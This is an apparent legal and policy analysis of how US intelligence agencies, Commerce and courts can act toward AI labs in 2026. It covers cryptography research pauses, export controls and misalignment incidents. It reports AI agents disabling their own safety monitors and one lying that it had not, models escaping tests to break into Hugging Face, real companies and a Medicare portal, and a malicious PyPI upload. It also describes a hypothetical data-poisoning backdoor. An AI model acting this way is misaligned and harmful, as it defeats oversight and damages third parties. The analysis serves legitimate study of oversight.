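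An AI lab can avoid this law fairly easily, because a secrecy order requires a patent application. A lab whose model found a weakness in a widely used code would have little reason to apply for a patent, and probably couldn't get one for a purely mathematical discovery. The act is more likely to affect a lab that tries to patent a new cipher or a chip designed for codebreaking.

### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

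Most academic cryptographers published papers instead of applying for patents, so secrecy orders did little to control their work. Arms export rules also covered cryptographic information, and seemed to require a license before a researcher could publish it. In May 1978, however, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that applying these rules to scientists' own ideas was unconstitutional. The rules were a prior restraint, meaning people needed the government's permission to speak, and they did not provide for prompt review by a judge.

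The NSA then asked the American Council on Education, which represents universities, to set up a study group on cryptography research. The group considered a statute that would have made prepublication review compulsory, but in February 1981 it recommended a voluntary system. Authors would send their papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes and would explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed, and an advisory committee would consider any disagreement. The author could still publish the paper unchanged. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he opposed such restraints on research outside the government.

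Many authors sent in their papers over the following years, although the system never became legally binding. The NSA asked for changes to only a few of the papers.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In the autumn of 2026, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The New York Times reported the request on December 3, some weeks after it was made, and Faisal (2026) summarizes the story in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, adds that Google also paused at the NSA's request. According to the story's sources, Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November.

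In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) is less certain that every lab complied. The labs had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely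 used cryptography. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

The statement mentions neither a pause nor a request from the NSA. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests the companies had doubts about stopping for long.

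Neither the statement nor the press reports identify a legal power behind the request. The NSA had an obvious reason to ask, since national security systems depend partly on commercial cryptography, and no law forbids it from asking. But its security mission gives it no authority over a private company's research.

The 1981 system was much easier for a researcher to refuse than the 2026 request. It covered finished papers, its procedure was public, and authors kept the final decision. The 2026 request applied to the research itself, and its exact terms are secret. But the government has a stronger case for secrecy now, because the labs have found weaknesses in codes that banks and hospitals already use, whereas Davida and Nicolai had invented ways to protect messages.

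According to The Jerusalem Post, the NSA has shown companies proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see any significant finding first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Seeing findings first would help the NSA warn the public, as it did on December 2, but the agency could also use an unpublished weakness to read foreign messages.

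Agreeing to secrecy could also subject a lab's research to export controls. Export rules generally exempt fundamental research that is intended for publication. A lab that promises not to publish may lose the exemption, and might then need a license to show the results to some of its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department could then enforce a restriction that began as an informal NSA request.

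### The export control order of June 12

The Commerce Department had already shown how quickly it could act. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic a letter about two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version with safeguards for general use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone.

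Export law can apply to people in the United States because giving controlled technology to a foreign national in California may count as exporting it to that person's country. Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department tell an individual company that it needs a license for a particular export. Just Security says the department has used these private "is informed" letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China. HSF Kramer describes the June letter as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

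The letter cited a risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report summarized in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic understood the immediate cause to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known software flaws, and found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. It complied but objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

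On June 26 Commerce allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

The order's legal basis is open to serious doubt. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that the letter applied to the models themselves, although the department has previously maintained that potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it. Chatbot customers see a model's answers but never receive its weights. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026).

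The 2018 act also makes such an order harder to challenge, because it exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge an agency in court. A company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that the department exceeded its powers. Anthropic chose to negotiate, but Legion sued. Legion is a legal technology company with staff in Canada who lost access to the models.

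The order did not entitle an intelligence agency to inspect the models or any of Anthropic's records. It matters to the agencies indirectly, because a lab that has lost its best product in an evening will probably be more reluctant to refuse the next official who asks for early access.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying it had previewed the model for the government and was limiting the launch at the government's request. Only a small group of partners got access, and OpenAI had told the government who they were. The company did not mention any order requiring it to wait. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

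In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner argues that no single step creates such a system, but that the administration now decides what standards the models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may use them. Conner had made the same argument in August for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same conclusion in June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

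The main objection relies on Executive Order 14409's licensing clause, but that clause does not limit export controls. Commerce's letter of June 12 therefore did not violate the clause, even though the letter literally imposed a license requirement. The clause also does not forbid officials to ask a company to delay a release.

Conner's description is therefore a fair account of how the largest labs now have to behave, but it goes too far if it implies a general legal duty. A lab that released a new model without asking anyone would break a licensing rule only if Commerce had sent it a letter or the model already fell under an existing export control. It would still be taking a large commercial risk.

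VandeHei's report gives Conner some further support. It says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. The report doesn't name the models or state whether the companies could have released them anyway, and those details would settle much of the argument.

An open licensing system might protect labs better than this one. A statute could require published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right to appeal to a judge. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several bills in Congress would create mandatory powers of this kind.

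### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Defense Department used its buying power to pressure Anthropic. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) says the department designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its Claude models for domestic mass surveillance and in fully autonomous lethal weapons.

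Supply-chain law mainly addresses threats from adversaries. Section 3252 of Title 10, for example, lets the department exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive systems because an adversary might sabotage or subvert those systems. The department would have a good reason to use such a power if a foreign intelligence service had planted a flaw in Claude, but its dispute with Anthropic was about how it could use a working model.

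A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center. HSF Kramer wrote in late June that the litigation was continuing and that decisions were expected by the fall. In August, the Center for American Progress wrote that the administration was still fighting for the designation in federal court.

The dispute matters for intelligence work because a lab's contract can forbid what the law allows. For instance, an agency may lawfully hold a large commercial data set about Americans, but a contract could stop it from using the lab's model to search the data for particular people. If the government can punish a lab for insisting on such terms, they protect the public much less. The agency may also find another supplier. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic.

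### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may ask a company to do something, argue with it and criticize it in public, but under the First Amendment they may not use threats to make it suppress speech. The Supreme Court set out this rule in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked the distributor in advance for cooperating, but noted that it could recommend prosecutions and had given the lists to the police. A police officer then visited to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the books.

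The commission had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, and Rhode Island argued that the commission was only giving advice. The court looked at what happened in practice and held that the system was an unlawful prior restraint. So a request from the NSA to a lab would not be lawful merely because the agency has no formal power over labs.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the rule to a regulator. The National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. A plaintiff must show conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts often consider four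 factors, which the justices treated as useful guides rather than a checklist. The table shows how they apply to the cryptography request.

| Factor | What is publicly known about the cryptography request |
|---|---|
| The official's words and tone | Press reports describe a request, but the wording is not public |
| The official's power over the company | The NSA has none over private research, though Commerce and the Pentagon have both used their powers against Anthropic |
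| Whether the company felt threatened | Three labs reportedly paused; OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended the government's right to make such decisions |
| Any mention of consequences | None reported |

On these facts, the request looks more like persuasion than coercion. The events of June might make a lab nervous about refusing, but a court would probably want evidence connecting those events to the request. If an NSA official had told Anthropic that pausing would earn its next model more favorable treatment from Commerce, the request would closely resemble Vullo's alleged offer to Lloyd's.

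It is also unclear how much of the request concerned speech. Publishing a paper on a weakness in a code is speech, and the government would bear a very heavy burden to justify stopping it in advance. Running a model for a month to look for the weakness is less clearly protected. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights are speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections anyway.

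The labs could most easily bring a case, since they know what the NSA told them. Other people would have more trouble because of *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), in which two states and five social media users sued over federal officials' efforts to get platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, and the plaintiffs could not adequately link particular removals to government pressure or show that such pressure was likely to harm them again.

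Suppose a university cryptographer finds that a commercial model will no longer help look for weaknesses in a common cipher. The cryptographer would have to show that the lab added the restriction because of the NSA. The lab could reply that it wanted to keep criminals from using its product, and this might well be true. The cryptographer probably could not prove otherwise without the NSA's messages to the lab, which are very hard to get because the agency has broad protection from disclosure requests.

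## Whether misalignment falls within any agency's remit

An intelligence agency can investigate why a model misbehaved only if the work falls within one of the agency's functions, whereas an official can ask a lab to delay a model without citing any legal power. No published court ruling or Justice Department opinion appears to decide whether misalignment falls within those functions. Most of the answer is inferred from the wording of Executive Order 12333, FISA and the federal computer crime statute, and a judge might read any of them differently.

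### The missing foreign actor

One argument that the law keeps intelligence agencies away from misalignment rests on the definitions of foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Both must involve a foreign government, organization or person, or international terrorists. None of these is involved when a model that an American company trained in San Francisco deletes tests it cannot pass. An agency looking into why the model did so would be asking about the company's own research, which probably counts as the "domestic activities" of a US person.

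FISA leads to the same result. The court can approve surveillance only of a foreign power or its agent, and an agent has to be a person. The broadest word in FISA's definition of a person is "entity", but it comes between "group" and "association" and most naturally means an organization. Even if a judge read "entity" to include software, the government would have to show that the software was working for a foreign power.

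This seems right as an argument against secret or compelled collection. The FBI could not get a FISA order to read a lab's messages on the grounds that the lab's model deceives people, and the NSA could not tap the lab on those grounds either. This would be true even if the model were very dangerous, because emergency surveillance under FISA also requires the target to be a foreign power or its agent.

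Agencies may still have some role in dealing with misaligned models, because they do more than collect foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. The NSA also protects national security systems, any intelligence agency can lend experts to another department, and the FBI investigates ordinary crimes. None of this work requires a foreign actor, and if a lab willingly shows an agency its own test records, the agency isn't conducting surveillance that a FISA judge would need to approve.

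It can also take time to find out whether a foreign actor is involved. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, found an intruder in its systems. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the company could tell an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was. Hugging Face went to the FBI. OpenAI did not tell Hugging Face until July 20 that OpenAI's own models were responsible, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. FBI agents could reasonably have treated the intrusion as possible foreign hacking until then, but afterwards it was at most a possible domestic crime.

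A model's location might also supply a foreign link. Suppose a lab's model copied itself onto a rented server in Singapore and kept running with nobody controlling it. The executive order's definition would not obviously cover this, because the only foreign person involved is renting out the server. FISA's wider definition of foreign intelligence information includes information about foreign territory that relates to American national security, so the NSA could argue that information about a dangerous model running in Singapore qualifies. It could not target the model itself under Section 702, because targets must be persons. It might be able to target the server's owner, but asking the owner to shut the server down would usually be quicker.

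Under these definitions, the CIA and NSA may study whether a Chinese company's model deceives its users, because that is information about a foreign organization. They could therefore have more freedom to investigate misalignment in Chinese models than in American ones.

### Consent and borrowed experts

A company's consent can give an intelligence agency access, but it does not bring misalignment within the agency's remit. In September Anthropic announced that it had agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension.

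METR needed only Anthropic's agreement to do this. The NSA could sign the same agreement, but the work would also have to serve one of the NSA's own functions, such as protecting a classified network. The CIA would have more trouble finding a suitable function because it has no general responsibility for protecting the government's computers.

An agency that relies on consent also depends on what the lab has noticed and chooses to report. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes how OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had used the site as a message board. Even a lab that wants to be open may miss things. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. It then found a fourth in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, and widened the search to roughly 481 million. Nobody could read that many, so Anthropic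 had Claude review the 9.2 million that a rough filter picked out. Government examiners would probably have to rely on the lab's own tools to search so much material.

Section 2.6(c) of Executive Order 12333, which lets intelligence agencies lend experts to other departments, is a better basis for examining misalignment itself. NSA specialists on loan to CAISI could investigate why a model deletes tests, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose work is not limited to foreign threats. The developer would have to agree, and CAISI would have to want to do the work. Once CAISI had finished, the NSA staff could not continue the examination for the NSA's own purposes without some other authority.

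### The agents that switched off their monitoring

In October OpenAI disclosed two cases that show how little the intelligence agencies can do about misalignment inside a company. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes agents that weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on October 3 an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system, after OpenAI had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app. Three days later an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not.

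OpenAI did not know whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation. It had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring turned off.

These cases are close to pure misalignment, so the agencies have very few grounds to act. The agents were working on OpenAI's own systems with OpenAI's permission, so there was no obvious crime for the FBI to investigate. No foreign power was involved, as far as anyone knows. CAISI could examine the agents if OpenAI agreed, and could bring in NSA specialists to help.

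If an agency used the same model on a classified network, the NSA could also claim that the matter fell within its remit, because an agent that switched off alerts would make intruders harder to detect. Even then, OpenAI would not have to explain what happened in October unless a contract required it.

The NSA's protective role does not extend to much of the government. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also reached the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. They obtained only public information, and OpenAI found no sign that the commission's systems had been compromised. If the agents had broken in, the Department of Homeland Security would have been the main agency responsible, because those networks are civilian.

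### Break-ins that no person intended

The FBI has a much stronger basis for acting when a model enters someone else's computer. The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Ballard Spahr, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned down. The test environment's only link to the internet ran through another company's software. On July 9 the models found a flaw in that software and got out. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face and carried out about 17,000 actions there.

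The four Claude incidents also happened during hacking exercises. A testing partner had built the exercises and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude it had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

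A person who did any of this on purpose would be committing a federal crime. The main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030), which Congress wrote with people in mind. According to Cohen and colleagues, no court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. They think prosecutors could use section 1030(a)(5)(B), which applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. In their view, a company might be reckless if it turned off a capable model's safeguards, told the model to exploit software flaws and left it a way to reach the internet.

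Recklessness, however, is the test only for the damage. The access itself must be intentional, and OpenAI meant its models to attack practice targets, not Hugging Face. The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't resolve this problem, because in both cases people intended their software to enter the computers concerned, even if they didn't intend all of the harm. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program, which he had designed to spread, got into university and military computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the company meant to send the software update that allegedly damaged a customer's car.

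Evidence about what the company knew could help prove intent. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. It would look like carelessness if nobody read the alert, but if a manager read it, understood that the models were attacking outside computers and let the tests continue, prosecutors would have a much better argument that the later access was intentional.

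Agencies might also try to treat the model's aims as the company's. A company can be criminally liable for what its employees and other agents do at work, but an agent under this rule is a person or firm acting for another. Calling AI software an "agent" doesn't bring it under the rule.

A case against Anthropic would probably be harder to prove, at least on the published facts. Suppose a company gave its human security tester the wrong address by mistake, and the tester broke into a stranger's server. The company would have been careless, but it would not have meant for anyone to enter that server without permission. A prosecutor would need evidence that Anthropic's staff knew about the open connection.

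The June executive order does not change what prosecutors have to prove. Section 4, printed in the Federal Register, directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". Cohen and colleagues write that companies may now face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months ago. Prosecution may well be more likely now, but a president cannot create a crime or remove the intent requirement by executive order.

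### Investigating without a clear crime

Doubts about intent wouldn't prevent the FBI from opening a preliminary investigation, or a grand jury from subpoenaing a lab's test logs. They would matter more if agents wanted a search warrant, which requires probable cause. An investigation could reveal a lot about how a model behaved, but its purpose would be to find out who knew what. The FBI could not order the lab to retrain the model.

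Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department appears to have announced a case over any of these incidents. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported in July that the FBI had declined to comment on the Hugging Face breach. That refusal proves little, because the bureau often will not confirm an investigation.

Other officials have been more open about their inquiries. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a Senate investigation led by the Republican Josh Hawley, and Newsday's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate questions from other lawmakers. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) complained in a multistate letter of August 4 that OpenAI had never confirmed that its test environment was isolated. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026)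 reports that the Delaware Department of Justice had subpoenaed the company by November.

Alabama's legal theory largely avoids the problem of intent. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) announces an investigation into whether OpenAI's failure to ensure that its products were safe broke the state's consumer protection laws. The state would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers, but it would have to connect an internal test to harm or deception affecting consumers.

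The NSA could not easily lend these states its experts. Section 2.6(c) allows such help to federal departments, but to local law enforcement only when lives are in danger. Section 2.6(d) more generally allows other assistance to civil authorities if no law precludes it, but using it to lend staff for a consumer protection case would largely defeat the limit in 2.6(c).

### The Australian Medicare portal

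In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government computer system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails that ministers gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. On June 19 it tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but there was no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

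OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12. On September 10, it emailed the agency that runs Medicare at a public inbox for security tips, where nobody noticed the message until the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident more than a week after the email.

American prosecutors would find intent even harder to prove here than in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI had asked for research, not any kind of hacking. Location would be less of an obstacle, because the computer crime statute covers foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communications. The FBI could also help Australian police if they asked.

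The agent's behavior would not fall within the CIA's or NSA's remit just because the victim was foreign. Foreign intelligence, as the order defines it, includes a foreign government's intentions, such as what Australian ministers plan to do about American AI companies. But the question of why an American company's agent attacked the portal is still about the American company.

Australia is considering ways to prosecute AI companies without proving intent. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. A government review suggested a "failure to prevent" offense, which would apply if a model did harm and its company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would have to prove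 inadequate precautions rather than intent to break in. The government also plans an AI safety regulator that could impose penalties. The government's AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would assess the models, so civilians would do that work.

### A model altered by a foreign service

Suppose a foreign intelligence service pays a contractor who prepares a lab's training data. The contractor adds a few thousand examples that teach the model to switch off security alerts whenever it works on code from one defense company. What the lab's staff see might closely resemble the October cases at OpenAI, but the cause would be sabotage for a foreign power, so investigating it would be counterintelligence.

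The FBI would lead inside the United States and could seek a FISA order against the contractor if it had probable cause. The CIA and NSA could look abroad for information about the service that paid for the work. The NSA could also protect any classified network that used the model. None of these powers would let an agency read all of the lab's research messages.

But the agencies would have to discover the sabotage before they could rely on it, and even a developer with full access may be unable to explain a fault. Anthropic searched its training data for the reason Mythos 5 had reasoned so badly and could not identify a single root cause. If agencies could treat every unexplained fault as possible foreign sabotage, the foreign-link requirement would mean very little for AI models. Operation CHAOS, the CIA's search for foreign backers of American protesters, went wrong in a similar way.

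A sensible rule would have agents ask the lab's permission to check for tampering, and use more intrusive methods only when they had specific evidence, such as payments from abroad to the contractor. The FBI's guidelines already encourage roughly this approach.

The table shows who could act in each case. The entries are inferences from the legal texts, because no court has ruled on any of these situations.

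| Case | Who could act, and on what basis | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents weaken monitoring | CAISI, with OpenAI's consent and borrowed NSA experts; the NSA itself, if a classified network uses the model | Force OpenAI to explain a fault in its own systems |
| OpenAI models enter Hugging Face | The FBI, under the computer crime statute | Convict anyone without proof of intentional access |
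| Claude models enter outside companies | The FBI on the same basis; CAISI and borrowed experts, with Anthropic's consent | Order Anthropic to retrain the models |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | The FBI, on its own initiative or at Australia's request | Treat the agent's behavior as foreign intelligence because the victim was foreign |
| Foreign service alters a model | The FBI, as counterintelligence; the CIA and NSA abroad; the NSA on classified networks | Use the case as a reason to monitor the whole lab |

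### What a hacking test would miss

No public instruction directs an intelligence agency to check American companies' models for misalignment, although an agency may be allowed to do so without one. The classified annex to NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security, could contain such an instruction. The tests that the June executive order assigns to the NSA cover only hacking.

The Mythos 5 incident shows how much a test of hacking skill can leave out. The model might have scored highly on such a test for the PyPI attack, but Anthropic was more worried about how it dealt with evidence that its targets were real. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran it from points in the middle of the incident with clearer evidence that the targets were real, it usually carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of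 the model that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue, and that it pursued the task recklessly.

To repeat these experiments, the NSA would need the original transcripts and the ability to restart the model partway through them. Some of Anthropic's other methods also required access to the model's internal activity. Ordinary customer access, which is enough for many hacking tests, would provide none of this.

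Some useful checks would be much simpler. Anthropic has since built a hacking exercise that cannot be solved without attacking something outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The NSA has people who could build exercises like this. The results would still need careful interpretation, because the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. No exercise of this kind would have caught the OpenAI agents that turned off their monitoring, because doing so took no hacking skill.

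An accidental break-in during testing would also be particularly awkward for an intelligence agency. The Hugging Face and Claude break-ins all began as tests of hacking skill with safeguards turned off. If an NSA test had the same kind of faulty connection, the agency's computers would be attacking a stranger's network, perhaps in another country whose government might not believe it was an accident. The computer crime statute exempts lawfully authorized intelligence activity, but an unplanned break-in would be hard to describe as authorized.

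### Whether intelligence agencies should have the job

Prominent supporters of the NSA's role, such as Representative Himes, have mostly discussed hacking, but there is also a reasonable case for involving the agencies in misalignment. The most damaging incidents of 2026 were computer break-ins, which the NSA understands better than most. Two of the first three organizations that Claude models broke into had not noticed, and OpenAI took about ten days to realize that its own models had escaped. Specialists in tracking intruders might have spotted either case sooner, and AI companies don't pay their salaries.

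The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, argues against relying on the NSA alone, because the same director sets the hacking threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that the Defense Department instead appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and leave the final decision to cleared officials. These centers take no money from the developers whose models they would test, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be more independent of the developers than of the government.

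Liu is writing about hacking tests, but the objection is stronger for misalignment. Whether a model can break into a piece of software has a definite answer, and a second examiner can check it by repeating the attempt. It is much harder to judge whether Mythos 5 believed the internet was a simulation. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude had believed its targets were part of the exercise. By September it had changed its mind, and it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. If the NSA had done the work and classified it, outside researchers could not have found a mistake like Anthropic's in July.

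The FBI's involvement has a different drawback, which is that it could make labs less candid. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision about safeguards before they make it, because a written risk assessment can be a defense against a charge of recklessness. This is good legal advice and good practice anyway, but a lab that expects prosecutors to read its account of an incident will probably let its lawyers decide what the account contains. Examiners who want to know why a model misbehaved need the embarrassing details. A civilian examiner with borrowed NSA specialists would only partly avoid this problem, since Commerce could also pass evidence of a crime to the FBI. A lab would want to know whether Commerce intended to do so before handing over its transcripts.

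## Who enforces the limits and who can change them, 1976 to 2026

An agency that works at a lab by agreement does not need a judge's permission, so someone else has to check that it stays within the law and the agreement. Two congressional committees, the agencies' inspectors general and the agencies' own lawyers do most of this checking, largely in secret. The FISA court and a federal privacy board oversee other kinds of intelligence work and would probably never hear about a voluntary test.

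### Who can see voluntary work with a lab

The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976, after the Church Committee's investigation, and the House created its own in 1977. The National Security Act requires agencies to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities. An NSA lawyer might argue that testing a model with its developer's permission is security work and not an intelligence activity, but the committees could still ask about it. The armed services committees also oversee the NSA, and the commerce committees oversee CAISI. If NSA specialists tested a model on loan to CAISI, each committee might see only part of the arrangement.

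The committees depend heavily on what the agencies tell them. In its 2026 bill, the House committee complains that a "significant" amount of intelligence funding is missing from the budget papers Congress receives, and that only one intelligence agency has ever received a clean financial audit, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The committee approved the bill in a closed session. Democrats will take control of both committees in January.

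Inspectors general investigate waste and lawbreaking inside the government. The NSA and CIA each have one, the Justice Department's inspector general covers the FBI, and the Commerce Department's covers CAISI. They can read an agency's files and subpoena documents from private companies, so an inspector could check whether an agency took more than a lab agreed to share, which nobody did for the telegraph companies in SHAMROCK.

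The main weakness of inspectors general is that the president can dismiss them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17, including the Defense Department's. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress proper notice, but did not reinstate them.

Christopher Fox, the inspector general for the whole Intelligence Community, wants the law enforcement powers that inspectors in cabinet departments have, such as the power to make arrests. The House bill would grant them. In a June statement quoted by Federal News Network, Fox argued that an inspector with these powers could have been "the missing institutional safeguard in earlier eras of intelligence abuse". That seems optimistic. Operation CHAOS went on for years because hardly anyone could review it, and the power to make arrests would not have changed that.

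Agency lawyers usually see a project first. For example, an agency's general counsel must approve each loan of experts to another department. But these lawyers advise the officials who want the project to go ahead. The Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615; U.S. Senate, 2026) would let the CIA's director choose the agency's general counsel, whom the president now appoints with the Senate's consent. This change may make it harder for the general counsel to say no to the director.

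Existing law also lets intelligence staff, including employees of contractors, take an urgent complaint to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees. An engineer at an AI lab with an intelligence contract could use this route. Before contacting the committees, the employee must get the Director of National Intelligence's instructions on how to do so securely. S. 4615 would remove that requirement if the director took more than seven days to reply.

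The work of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board led the CIA in 2022 to publish material about its activities. Congress assigned the board to review the government's counterterrorism work, so most work with AI labs is outside its remit. The board lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member. Unless new appointments have restored the quorum, the board cannot open major reviews even within its remit.

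| Body | Can it see voluntary work with a lab? | Condition in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Yes, if an agency reports it or members ask | Working, with a change of party control in January |
| Inspectors general | Yes, and they can subpoena the lab's documents | Working, but less secure in their jobs since 2025 |
| Agency lawyers | Yes, usually before it starts | Working; S. 4615 would change how some get their jobs |
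| FISA court | No, because nobody needs its approval | Working, though its main ruling of 2026 is still secret |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Only if the work concerns terrorism | Lost its quorum in January 2025 |

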